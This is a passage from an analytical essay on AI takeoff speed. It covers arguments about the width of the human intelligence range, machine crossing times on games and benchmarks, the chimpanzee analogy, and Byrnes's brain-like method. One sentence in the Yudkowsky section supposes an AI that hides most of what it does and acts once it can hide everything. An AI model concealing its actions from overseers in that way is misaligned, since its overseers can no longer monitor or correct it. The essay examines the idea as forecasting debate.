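Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of the argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay. He writes that in everyday life people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He replaces it with a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left, with the two people side by side. The line continues toward imaginary minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had seen the diagram at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

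Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. Human brains are nearly alike, compared with the brains of other animals or with other minds that engineers might build. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.
2. So the distance from the least able person to the most able is small on any scale that covers all minds.
3. AI moves along that scale without slowing down much near people.
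4. So AI crosses the human range almost at once.

Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the idea that the human range is narrow with hypothetical dates. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all we know it could match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

"Distance" can mean how much two brains differ in design, how much they differ in performance, or how much work engineers would need to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky's essay is about "brain-design-distance", but forecasting a takeoff requires an estimate of the engineering work. The argument also compares the gap between two people with the gap between people and the minds below them, which requires measuring the size of each gap as well as ranking the minds.

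### Broken parts

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains doesn't mean a machine can easily be improved from the bottom of the human range to the top. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. An enthusiast building his own car might think that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon go as fast as the best cars in the yard. But a slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel tank, which somebody could fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. The enthusiast still has to do that design work, which might take the equivalent of two centuries.

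People may differ in the same way. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones appear in every generation, and this balance leaves some people less able than others. That would happen whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so the spread of human ability is poor evidence of how hard one is to design. Grace allows one exception, where the harm from a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter brain.

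Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI surpassed dead people years ago without then quickly surpassing living ones. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace accepted this, because her point was that brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace thought it would be strange for engineers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. But something like this happened when OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. The model could apparently already play much better than it had at first. Engineers can make such repairs very quickly, but each one works only once.

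Grace's reply removes one reason to expect a fast crossing but gives little reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* goes further, arguing that the range of performance is wide. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts takes such figures to suggest that the gap between genius and mediocre ability is many times larger than the gap between mediocre ability and the bottom.

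This argument also relies on distances along a scale, and output need not rise in proportion to ability. If writing a paper takes five steps and output is the product of ability at each, someone 60% better at every step would produce about ten times as much. AI Impacts admits that it has no general measure that makes sense for all possible minds and relies on an intuitive spectrum instead.

### Alexander's explanations

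Alexander had found the narrow-range argument convincing, but Grace's data on chess and other games showed that machines took decades to get from mediocre human play to the best. He considered four explanations.

Harmful mutations might explain why people differ in intelligence. Alexander thought this did not address the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

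Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players using more of the brain's real power, which would make the human range at chess unusually wide. But driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains presumably do directly. Even so, Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers.

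A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but handles ice badly, so its average ability may fall inside the human range even though no single ability does. Alexander found it surprising that averages would fall there so often. A commenter offered a likely reason, which is that people arrange contests with computers only at tasks where both sides have a chance, and not at tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

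The human range may be wide, with Einstein perhaps as far above the average person as the average person is above a mouse. On an invented "zoological IQ", Alexander gives mice 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 and kept the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, and would spend most of them within the human range.

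Alexander thought the wide range fitted the data best, though he found it shocking. To check it against a real measure, he tried the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if we compare ratios (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger if we compare differences (five units against two). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and nothing about brains settles the choice.

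A wide range wouldn't guarantee a slow crossing either. Alexander reasons that if evolution took people so far beyond other animals in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up past a certain level. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

### Two attempts to choose the units

Matthew Barnett thinks the two sides are partly measuring different things. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, he separates the ability to learn from competence at what one has learned. People read and follow lectures at fairly similar speeds, so he expects the range of learning ability to be small. Competence varies far more because people practise such different amounts. Magnus Carlsen, for example, has played chess for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett accepts that Grace's broken parts explain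 much of the remaining variation, such as why some people can't learn calculus however hard they try.

Machines can surpass people in competence without surpassing them in learning ability. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to become as good as the Go champion Lee Sedol, who has played about 50,000, so it learned about two thousand times less efficiently from each game. A narrow range of human learning ability is therefore weak evidence about how soon machines will cross the range of human competence.

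A forum user took a different approach and tried to express the human range in computing power. In a toy model, tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, asks how much neuron counts would have to vary if they explained all the differences in intelligence. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

1. The number of neurons in the cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17% of the average.
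2. Brain volume, a stand-in for neuron count, explains perhaps 5% of the variance in intelligence test results. For neurons to explain all of it, their standard deviation would have to be about 4.5 times larger, or 76%.
3. The most extreme of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average. That gives 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or roughly six times the average number of "effective" neurons.
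4. A language model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the computing power to train well, because it also needs more data. This is slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

On that estimate, AI would take at most a few years to go from an ordinary person's level to a historic genius's. But the model assumes that ability follows a bell curve. A commenter pointed out that test publishers rescale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the shape of the scores is no evidence for the shape of ability. If the causes of intelligence multiply instead of adding, the top of the human range could be much further from the average. The bottom of the curve is clearly wrong, since a standard deviation of 76% of the mean would give about one person in eleven a negative number of effective neurons.

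### How long machines took on single skills

We can date when machines crossed the human range at chess or Go without a general scale of intelligence. AI Impacts (2020) published crossing times for five skills: chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the strategy video game StarCraft, and ImageNet, in which a program sorts a large collection of pictures into categories, with five guesses for each picture.

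| Skill | Start of the human range | End of the range used | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A beginner, rated 800 Elo | The highest-rated person at the time | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Go | A beginner, ranked 30 kyu | The world's top player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | A novice | Roughly the world champion | About 1956–1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | Someone who recently learned the game | A strong professional | 1998–2018 | About 21 |
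| ImageNet | An untrained person, 81% correct | A trained person, 94.9% correct | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The chess figure has a firm end date but a poorly supported start date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from a chart that gives no source. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated person. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish ratings of computers. It puts the best listed program at 1631 in 1984 and machines above people by 2005.

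Elo points also make it possible to compare rates of progress. Machines gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since machines passed people. Ratings that far above any human player are hard to compare with human ones, but chess programs apparently didn't speed up much after passing the human level. Bostrom was right that they wouldn't stall there, but they took half a century to cross the human range because in chess it spans two thousand points. The first complete chess program probably already played like a beginner, so almost none of the progress came before the human range.

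The dates for the other games are less precise. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which rarely entered human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) ends with Chinook, which drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its early date from private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Korzekwa also notes that the final opponent was a strong professional but not the world's best player, and that the comparison depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than a person can.

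ImageNet is the exception, since AI crossed the human range in three years, but that range is the least certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained level on the median of five people, including some of the researchers' friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. The trained level comes from one person who had learned many of the categories and made errors on 5.1% of the pictures. People don't compete at sorting these pictures as they do at chess, so nobody knows how good a lifelong expert would be, and a better expert would have made the crossing longer.

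The time machines take to cross the human range in a single skill can be decades or months, depending on the endpoints chosen. Alexander had earlier used Go as evidence for a fast takeoff, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol within six months. That progress covers only the top of the human range. AlphaGo Zero covered the whole range in three days, measured from the start of its training. A participant in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, rejects this measurement because Go programs had reached the level of a weak player decades before. He measures from the first artificial system to reach that level.

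His rule is right for measuring how long a field took, but less clearly right for a takeoff, as he partly concedes. The three days came after decades of research, but once researchers had the method, a new system could pass through the human range faster than people could react. If somebody found a comparably good method for science while AI was still worse than people at science, the training time would matter more than the field's history.

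### ARC-AGI-2

A more recent crossing took nine months. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, was released in 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and it treats anything under 5% as noise. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, well above the 60% that human test-takers had averaged.

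ARC Prize made a steep rise in machine scores more likely by looking for tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it had between two and ten members of the public try each task, and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Because the test left out tasks that AI could already do, the machines' starting score was near zero. If it had included puzzles that programs could already solve in 2015, the same machines would have shown a longer and more gradual rise.

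AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to go from beginner level to near the top of the human range, while 60% is an average, somewhere in the middle. In chess, an average player has a rating of about 1500, and programs had passed that by 1984, so stopping there would shorten the crossing from 49 years to at most 27. Nine months is still far less than 27 years, but comparing it with 49 exaggerates the difference.

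The human score also rises when researchers combine people's results. On *ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of analogy puzzles, people average 69%, but they score 96% if a task counts as solved whenever at least two of them solved it. By the two-solver rule, people score 100% on ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize removed every task that didn't meet it. Gemini 3 Deep Think scores above the human average on ARC-AGI-2 but below the two-solver score, which perhaps no individual could reach. *H-ARC* (2024) similarly found that at least one of about ten people had solved 98.8% of the tasks in the first ARC set. Determining when AI crosses the full human range would require the scores of the weakest and strongest individuals on the same tasks.

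### Whether crossings have become faster

Crossings that began later took steadily less time: about 38 and 49 years for the games whose crossings began in the 1950s, about 21 for StarCraft, three for ImageNet and less than one for the part of the range measured on ARC-AGI-2. Some of this pattern comes from the date of the list, because in 2020 AI Impacts could time only crossings that had finished. A crossing that began in 2012 could be included only if it took eight years or less.

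Progress was slow in some tasks, including driving and some kinds of object handling. AI Impacts thought robots were still clumsy at such handling and knew of nobody who expected them to reach normal human ability soon. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease from images started just below the level of expert specialists and still took about ten years to reach it. Most of the crossings of the human range that took a long time were in board games, where ratings, teachers and lifelong careers widen that range.

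Comparing similar tests avoids some of these problems. On the first ARC set, the winning program from a 2020 contest scored 17% and the leading one from 2024 scored 56%, a gain of 39 points in four years. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format with harder tasks, the best score rose by more than 80 points in nine months. Contest entries run under tight limits on computing power and commercial models don't, so part of the difference comes from greater spending on computing. Even so, progress on this kind of puzzle has very probably sped up.

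Machines took more than a few days to cross the human range in each of these fields, even where a single program crossed it in days. Quick crossings in individual skills would produce a fast takeoff only if they came close together. Machines passed the best people at draughts in about 1994, at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. Even if each crossing had taken only a week, more than two decades would have separated the first from the last.

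## Whether one missing ingredient could cause a jump

Machines would pass people at many skills at nearly the same time if one discovery improved all those skills at once. People who expect such a discovery usually point to human evolution.

### The chimpanzee comparison

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and the two species still have very similar brains. But people have built nuclear reactors and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. The argument for a jump in AI starts from this difference.

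1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in design.
2. The two species' effects on the world differ enormously.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do.
4. AI may lack some equally small ingredient, and whoever finds it will see a sudden leap.

This argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, so Kelly's objection to ladders of intelligence doesn't apply to it. A biologist can compare brains by counting the genes that differ or the years since the species separated. The second step needs only a ranking by effects on the world, and people rank above chimpanzees whether we count buildings, tools or square kilometres of land they control.

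The comparison also helps test arguments that rule out rapid progress altogether. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* objected that the post proved too much, because if brains are already reasonably efficient and intelligence grows smoothly with computation, people should never have pulled so far ahead of other animals.

People with brains much like ours hunted and gathered for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Whatever the missing ingredient was, it took thousands of generations to show its full effect, because each generation had to add to what the last one knew. An AI might skip most of that wait, since people have already written so much down.

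Researchers also disagree about what the ingredient was. Many animals pass on traditions, but Stout and Hecht (2017) note that no other species comes close to the extent, diversity and complexity of human culture. One explanation, which they call "individual cognition", is that people built richer cultures mainly because evolution had made each person more intelligent. Another is that language let people pool what they knew, which is close to Chollet's view that most human intelligence is stored in civilization. If this pooling was the ingredient, language models may already have part of it, because they learn from the pooled knowledge.

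### What natural selection favored

Christiano accepts that the gap is real, but he doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes Christiano's 2018 reply at length and calls its five-step argument "changing selection pressures".

1. Natural selection favors whatever helps an individual animal leave descendants. A chimpanzee gets little help from skill at technology or science, or from passing on knowledge.
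2. Selection can't look ahead to the skills that distant descendants will need. It also gives little credit to someone who teaches the next generation, even if the group benefits hugely.
3. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these skills could go unused for a very long time. When circumstances changed and the skills began to pay, they improved fast.
4. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so if a simple change makes systems much more useful, somebody will probably make it early, while the systems are still weak.
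5. The usefulness of the best available system should therefore rise fairly smoothly.

Christiano observes that the same thing happens with ordinary products. Manufacturers gradually improve the features they compete on, while features nobody is working on can change abruptly. Car makers compete on price and comfort, for example, but the shape of the headlights can change completely from one model to the next. He thinks the ability to build a civilization could change abruptly in the same way, because evolution was not selecting for it.

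If he is right, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee will be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Breeding animals for human-like success could presumably produce one with a chimpanzee-sized brain that did human tasks somewhat worse than people do. AI at that stage would already be doing a good share of human work, so the last step to the human level would be small.

His claim is about usefulness, which he measures by how fast world output doubles, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence either.

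Christiano also argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans can only raise the probability of jumps so far. Suppose you think there is an even chance that evolution's other priorities would produce a gap this large even if intelligence improves smoothly. Seeing the gap can then at most double the odds that intelligence comes in jumps, so if you started out giving jumps a 10% chance, you should end up no higher than about 18%. That limit is lower if you find his explanation more plausible.

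This limits the evidence for a jump, but it is not evidence that progress would be smooth. That evidence has to come from the fourth step, which concerns what developers do.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the reply in an online exchange. Yudkowsky first answered that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because they lack generality. Building one takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and natural selection was never going to train an animal in each separately. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and they turned out to be general enough for all these subjects.

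He then argues that natural selection, which works by adding genes, had time to add only a few between the common ancestor and us. If so few genes brought so many new abilities, some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must bring many abilities at once. On this argument, that is a fact about which minds are possible, and it holds regardless of what selection favored.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every ability needs its own machinery. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who agrees that simple and powerful changes exist but asks when somebody would find them. If such a change would make even a weak system more useful, developers looking for usefulness should find it early. There would then be no later system that lacks only that change and leaps ahead once it is added. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He writes that neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved to be general, so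 the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for generality directly. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though shallower.

His other main objection is to the idea that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one. AlphaGo added only a little new technology to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. He suggests that no paper with all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin led, a year earlier, to a currency with a tenth of its transactions. Before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, other piles came close but produced hardly any power.

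Some of his thresholds lie outside the machine. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was the first version good enough to start replacing other methods. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little while approval takes months. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, but it may act once it can hide everything. In each case, ability could rise smoothly and still have sudden effects.

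These examples show that a smooth input doesn't always have a smooth effect, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them from inventions famous for breaking through. He had trouble thinking of a clear case where a smooth input did have a smooth effect, but there are many in ordinary software. For example, last year's audio player has most of the code of this year's and provides most of the benefit.

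Yudkowsky also calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano sets the chimpanzee example aside because evolution differs from AI research, then goes back to assuming smooth progress without explaining why design and effect would be related that way. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky's alternative has the same gap, because he doesn't know that AI research has missed a small change with a wide effect like the one evolution found.

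### Whether an animal could have had culture sooner

To locate the disagreement, Ngo focused on the ability to accumulate culture, since most intellectual work builds on what other people have learned. He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo roughly estimated the probability of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second.

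For the first question, he considered three explanations of why no other species has anything like human culture.

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not much use until an animal is already good at thinking and getting along with others | 40% | A system could gain a lot quickly once its other abilities are in place |
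| They would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favor them | 45% | Developers who do favor them would see steadier progress |
| They are too complex for an animal without those other abilities to acquire | 15% | Some skills could arrive quickly once others exist |

Simple mathematics supports the first explanation. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the first mistake then comes at link 1 ÷ (1 − p) in the chain of learners. That is the tenth link if p is 90%, the twentieth if it is 95%, and the hundredth if it is 99%. The same five-point increase from 50% to 55% moves the first mistake only from link 2 to link 2.2. A species whose copying improves at a steady pace could therefore see almost no benefit for a long time and then a great deal. In practice, some skills are much easier to copy than others, so they would improve sharply at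 different times, and the total would rise less abruptly than any one of them.

The second explanation is closest to Christiano's. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to worry about lies. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to other kinds of cooperation, often by starting with their relatives, so it is odd that none got further with culture. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine people breeding useful cultural skills into chimpanzees over a few thousand years.

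Ngo's doubts about the second question do more damage to Christiano's argument. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen a culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one. Three features of modern AI make such oversights more likely or more serious.

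Computing power keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. If good ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing will smooth out the gaps between ideas. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea found ten years late will run on much more powerful machines and cause a much bigger jump. Ngo thought the second case was becoming more plausible.

A neural network's details also come from an automatic training process rather than from its developers. People understand the result poorly, so developers may not notice what is missing. They may also be unable to train for what they want. They could end up training on whatever is easy to measure and hoping that other abilities follow, which would make their method much like natural selection.

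If the two questions were independent, Ngo's figures would give Christiano only a 15% chance of being right on both. But Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the arguments were speculative and covered a small part of what matters. Developers also don't have to find every simple change immediately to do much better than evolution. Natural selection may have ignored cultural skills for millions of years, but if a company overlooks a profitable idea, a rival might find it within a year.

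Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects a more elaborate version of the evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human learning, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could build them in. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than the training itself. One difference seems important. Genes carry almost nothing that an animal learns during its life, so before culture, our ancestors had almost no way of preserving knowledge across generations. By contrast, AI developers can already copy everything a model has learned to as many machines as they like.

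### How rare large jumps are

If we can conclude so little from evolution, the history of technology may be a better guide. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines how often technologies jump, and then whether anything about AI makes a jump more likely than usual.

The researchers measure a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, and they use their judgment to decide what that rate was. In a list of chess program ratings, they find a step in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress.

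They conclude that discontinuities of more than about ten years of progress are rare on measures that people naturally care about. At the time of the review, they had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. A rate can't be calculated from five cases without counting the trends in which a jump could have occurred, so "rare" was partly an impression.

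Besides the chimpanzee comparison, the review covers other reasons people give for expecting a jump near the arrival of human-level AI.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence may come from one simple algorithm, so finding it would be one huge step | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare |
| Somewhat larger brains seem to bring much greater abilities, so more hardware might too | If hardware paid off that well, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it |
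| Once one system exists, its owner can run a huge number of copies | The copies would mostly replace copies of slightly worse software |
| A new kind of technology may start at a high level | If the level mattered, some broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit, would jump too, and that is rare |
| AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, may have been a jump | AI Impacts had not checked, and one case would say little about where to expect the next |

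AI Impacts found none of the reasons convincing, though it called the question open. Its answers rely heavily on the low base rate of jumps. That is a sensible reply to an argument that would apply to any product, such as the one about copies, but a weaker reply to a specific claim about how intelligence works. AI Impacts says it would take the one-algorithm argument seriously if somebody showed both that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

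The count of past jumps also depends on which measures are included. AI Impacts leaves out cases where a quantity rises from zero, because otherwise every new product, such as the first scooter of a new brand, would count as an infinite discontinuity. This rule is reasonable, but much of the comparison between humans and chimpanzees consists of such cases. Yudkowsky asks where the chimpanzees are that got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Measured by distance travelled toward the Moon, all human progress was a rise from zero. On a broader measure, such as how many members of a species the land can feed, humans were much closer to other apes for most of their history.

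In AI, too, whether progress appears to jump depends on the measure. ARC-AGI-3 scores leapt in 2026 while the Epoch index stayed near its trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual afterwards, once people know what to graph, even if it looked gradual to no one at the time. Someone who wants to find a jump can likewise search for a graph that has one. A forecast of gradual progress or of a jump therefore means much more if the forecaster names the measure beforehand.

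### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed recent argument that intelligence is unusually simple. He predicts that large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them. He expects somebody to discover a different method, closer to how the brain learns, in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

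Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random settings and is repeated across a hundred million similar units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Eight billion people have roughly that design, and between them they have learned farming, physics and how to run companies, none of which their ancestors did on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found.

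Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate two stages of the new method. At the first, it is clearly relevant because it does impressive intellectual work that LLMs can't do. At the second, it figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

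Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because people could recognize the first stage from the work the system does, and the second stage is close to dominance. It doesn't depend on AI improving itself either, which he thinks will happen, but only after the important part is over.

Byrnes argues that the second stage would follow soon after the first because a brain-like system would learn differently from LLMs. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which takes them a long way quickly and then leaves them near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as children without a language have done by inventing one, so anything that could stop it above the human level would probably have stopped it at a lower level. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, for which reaching the level of a skilled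 player was most of the work. He also expects training to need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, so a small group could train one without investors or customers.

Byrnes accepts that where there is a lot of money to be made, breakthroughs rarely come years later than they could have, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait for a new paradigm from the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. The current kind of language model is nine years old, which suggests nine more years. The essay argues that any successor would use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it would have a good deal in common with today's systems.

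### Objections to Byrnes

One commenter's main argument in reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is a version of Christiano's. Before anyone has the complete method, somebody will have a worse version of it. That version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain, but developers have enormous data centers to run it on. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the early version with LLMs, which would spread its effects over a longer time.

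He doesn't think a simple core leads to quick development. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from that core to today's models still took years of research.

He also estimated that multiplying AlphaZero's computing power by ten moved it up by two to four standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. He places a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, a gap that would take between 30 and 300 times as much computing power to close. For AI in general, he expects more like 1.2 standard deviations for each factor of ten around the level of the best people. If that rate held over the whole gap, closing it would take nearly forty thousand times as much. AI could cross the gap quickly if it needed only the smaller increase, but the larger one would take years of building data centers unless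 developers' methods improved a great deal.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, each useful when it appeared, because evolution proceeds by small steps and keeps only those that help or at least do little harm. If there are twenty parts, researchers may find a few, build a modest kind of general AI, and then spend a long time finding the rest.

But people don't have to find the parts in the order they evolved. A third commenter pointed out that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in, even though its inventors developed it from cruder engines that worked. Also, rats may already have every essential part, and later evolution may only have improved things like blood supply, which AI developers can replace by buying more hardware.

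Byrnes answered that a brain-like system with parts missing won't do anything that LLMs can't already do. He said it will become impressive only when it is almost finished, so weak versions will exist but will be of little use. He compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. His critic replied that those programs played quite well, so the comparison implies that LLMs will automate a large share of human work before the new method arrives. That scenario is very different from one in which a small group surprises an unprepared world.

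Another objection is that the ingredient may not be missing. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter added that several quite different network designs now match the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, without clearly beating it. This suggests that most of the gains come from scale and that design matters less than Byrnes thinks.

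The cortex proves that a method can learn a great deal from little data, but not that the method is easy to find or that half of it would be useless without the rest. Byrnes's forecast of a jump depends on half the method being useless. He makes plain that his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess, but his claim is still more definite than most in this debate because he specifies a starting point, an end point and the amount of work between them.

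### What would count as evidence

Smooth progress in LLMs is poor evidence against a jump, because the people who predict one expect smooth progress too. Byrnes thinks LLMs will keep getting better and cheaper until something else overtakes them. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the world ends abruptly. Almost any trend before the event would fit their forecasts, so these trends can't refute or support them.

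The abilities LLMs eventually reach will be more informative. Byrnes says no AI can yet found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and he predicts that LLMs never will. If an LLM did, it would be hard to argue that LLMs lack the core of intelligence. If they stalled well short of that for years, despite much more computing power and training, a missing ingredient would look more likely.

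Changes of method are a better test of Christiano's view. Reasoning models made the Epoch index rise faster but didn't make it jump, which fits his expectations, though Byrnes could fairly reply that reasoning models are still LLMs. Christiano's view would be harder to defend if, within a few months, a method that had only ever solved toy problems overtook the best models in many unrelated fields rather than on one benchmark, particularly if it used little computing power.

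The key period is between when a new method first does useful work and when it surpasses people. Christiano expects weaker systems to transform the economy during that time. Byrnes expects the period to last at most two years, with hardly anyone using the method. His main critic expects big parts of AI research to be automated more than a year before superintelligence can run on a gaming graphics card. A gap of eighteen months would fit both Byrnes's timing and his critic's, but they would still disagree about whether the rest of the world would notice anything during it.

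## Self-improvement described as growth in intelligence

Byrnes expects the important part of a takeoff to be over before AI does much to improve itself. The classical argument for a hard takeoff instead relies only on the feedback that Good described in 1965, in which better machines design better machines. Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before, which determines whether the process speeds up, holds steady or dies out. Writers who tried to work this out mostly treated intelligence as a quantity that grows.

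### Proportional returns

The philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, as he worded it in 2010, is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent ...". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes and criticizes this thesis.

Suppose each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations, the latest system is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. This takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, but only about ten weeks if each takes a day. So the ability of each system to design a more intelligent one doesn't by itself make a takeoff fast.

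"Ten percent more intelligent" is also meaningful only on a ratio scale, and nobody has one for intelligence. Chalmers partly avoids this difficulty. In Hutter's summary, Chalmers holds that something like intelligence exists, that many mental capacities correlate with it, and that because those capacities might grow explosively, intelligence might too. Thorstad adds that Chalmers could replace "intelligence" throughout with another term, such as "ability to design AI systems." Engineers might be able to measure that ability, for example by timing design work.

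As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in results, because Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Calling Turing's advantage "small" also requires a scale, as did the argument about Einstein and the village idiot.

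### The return on an improvement

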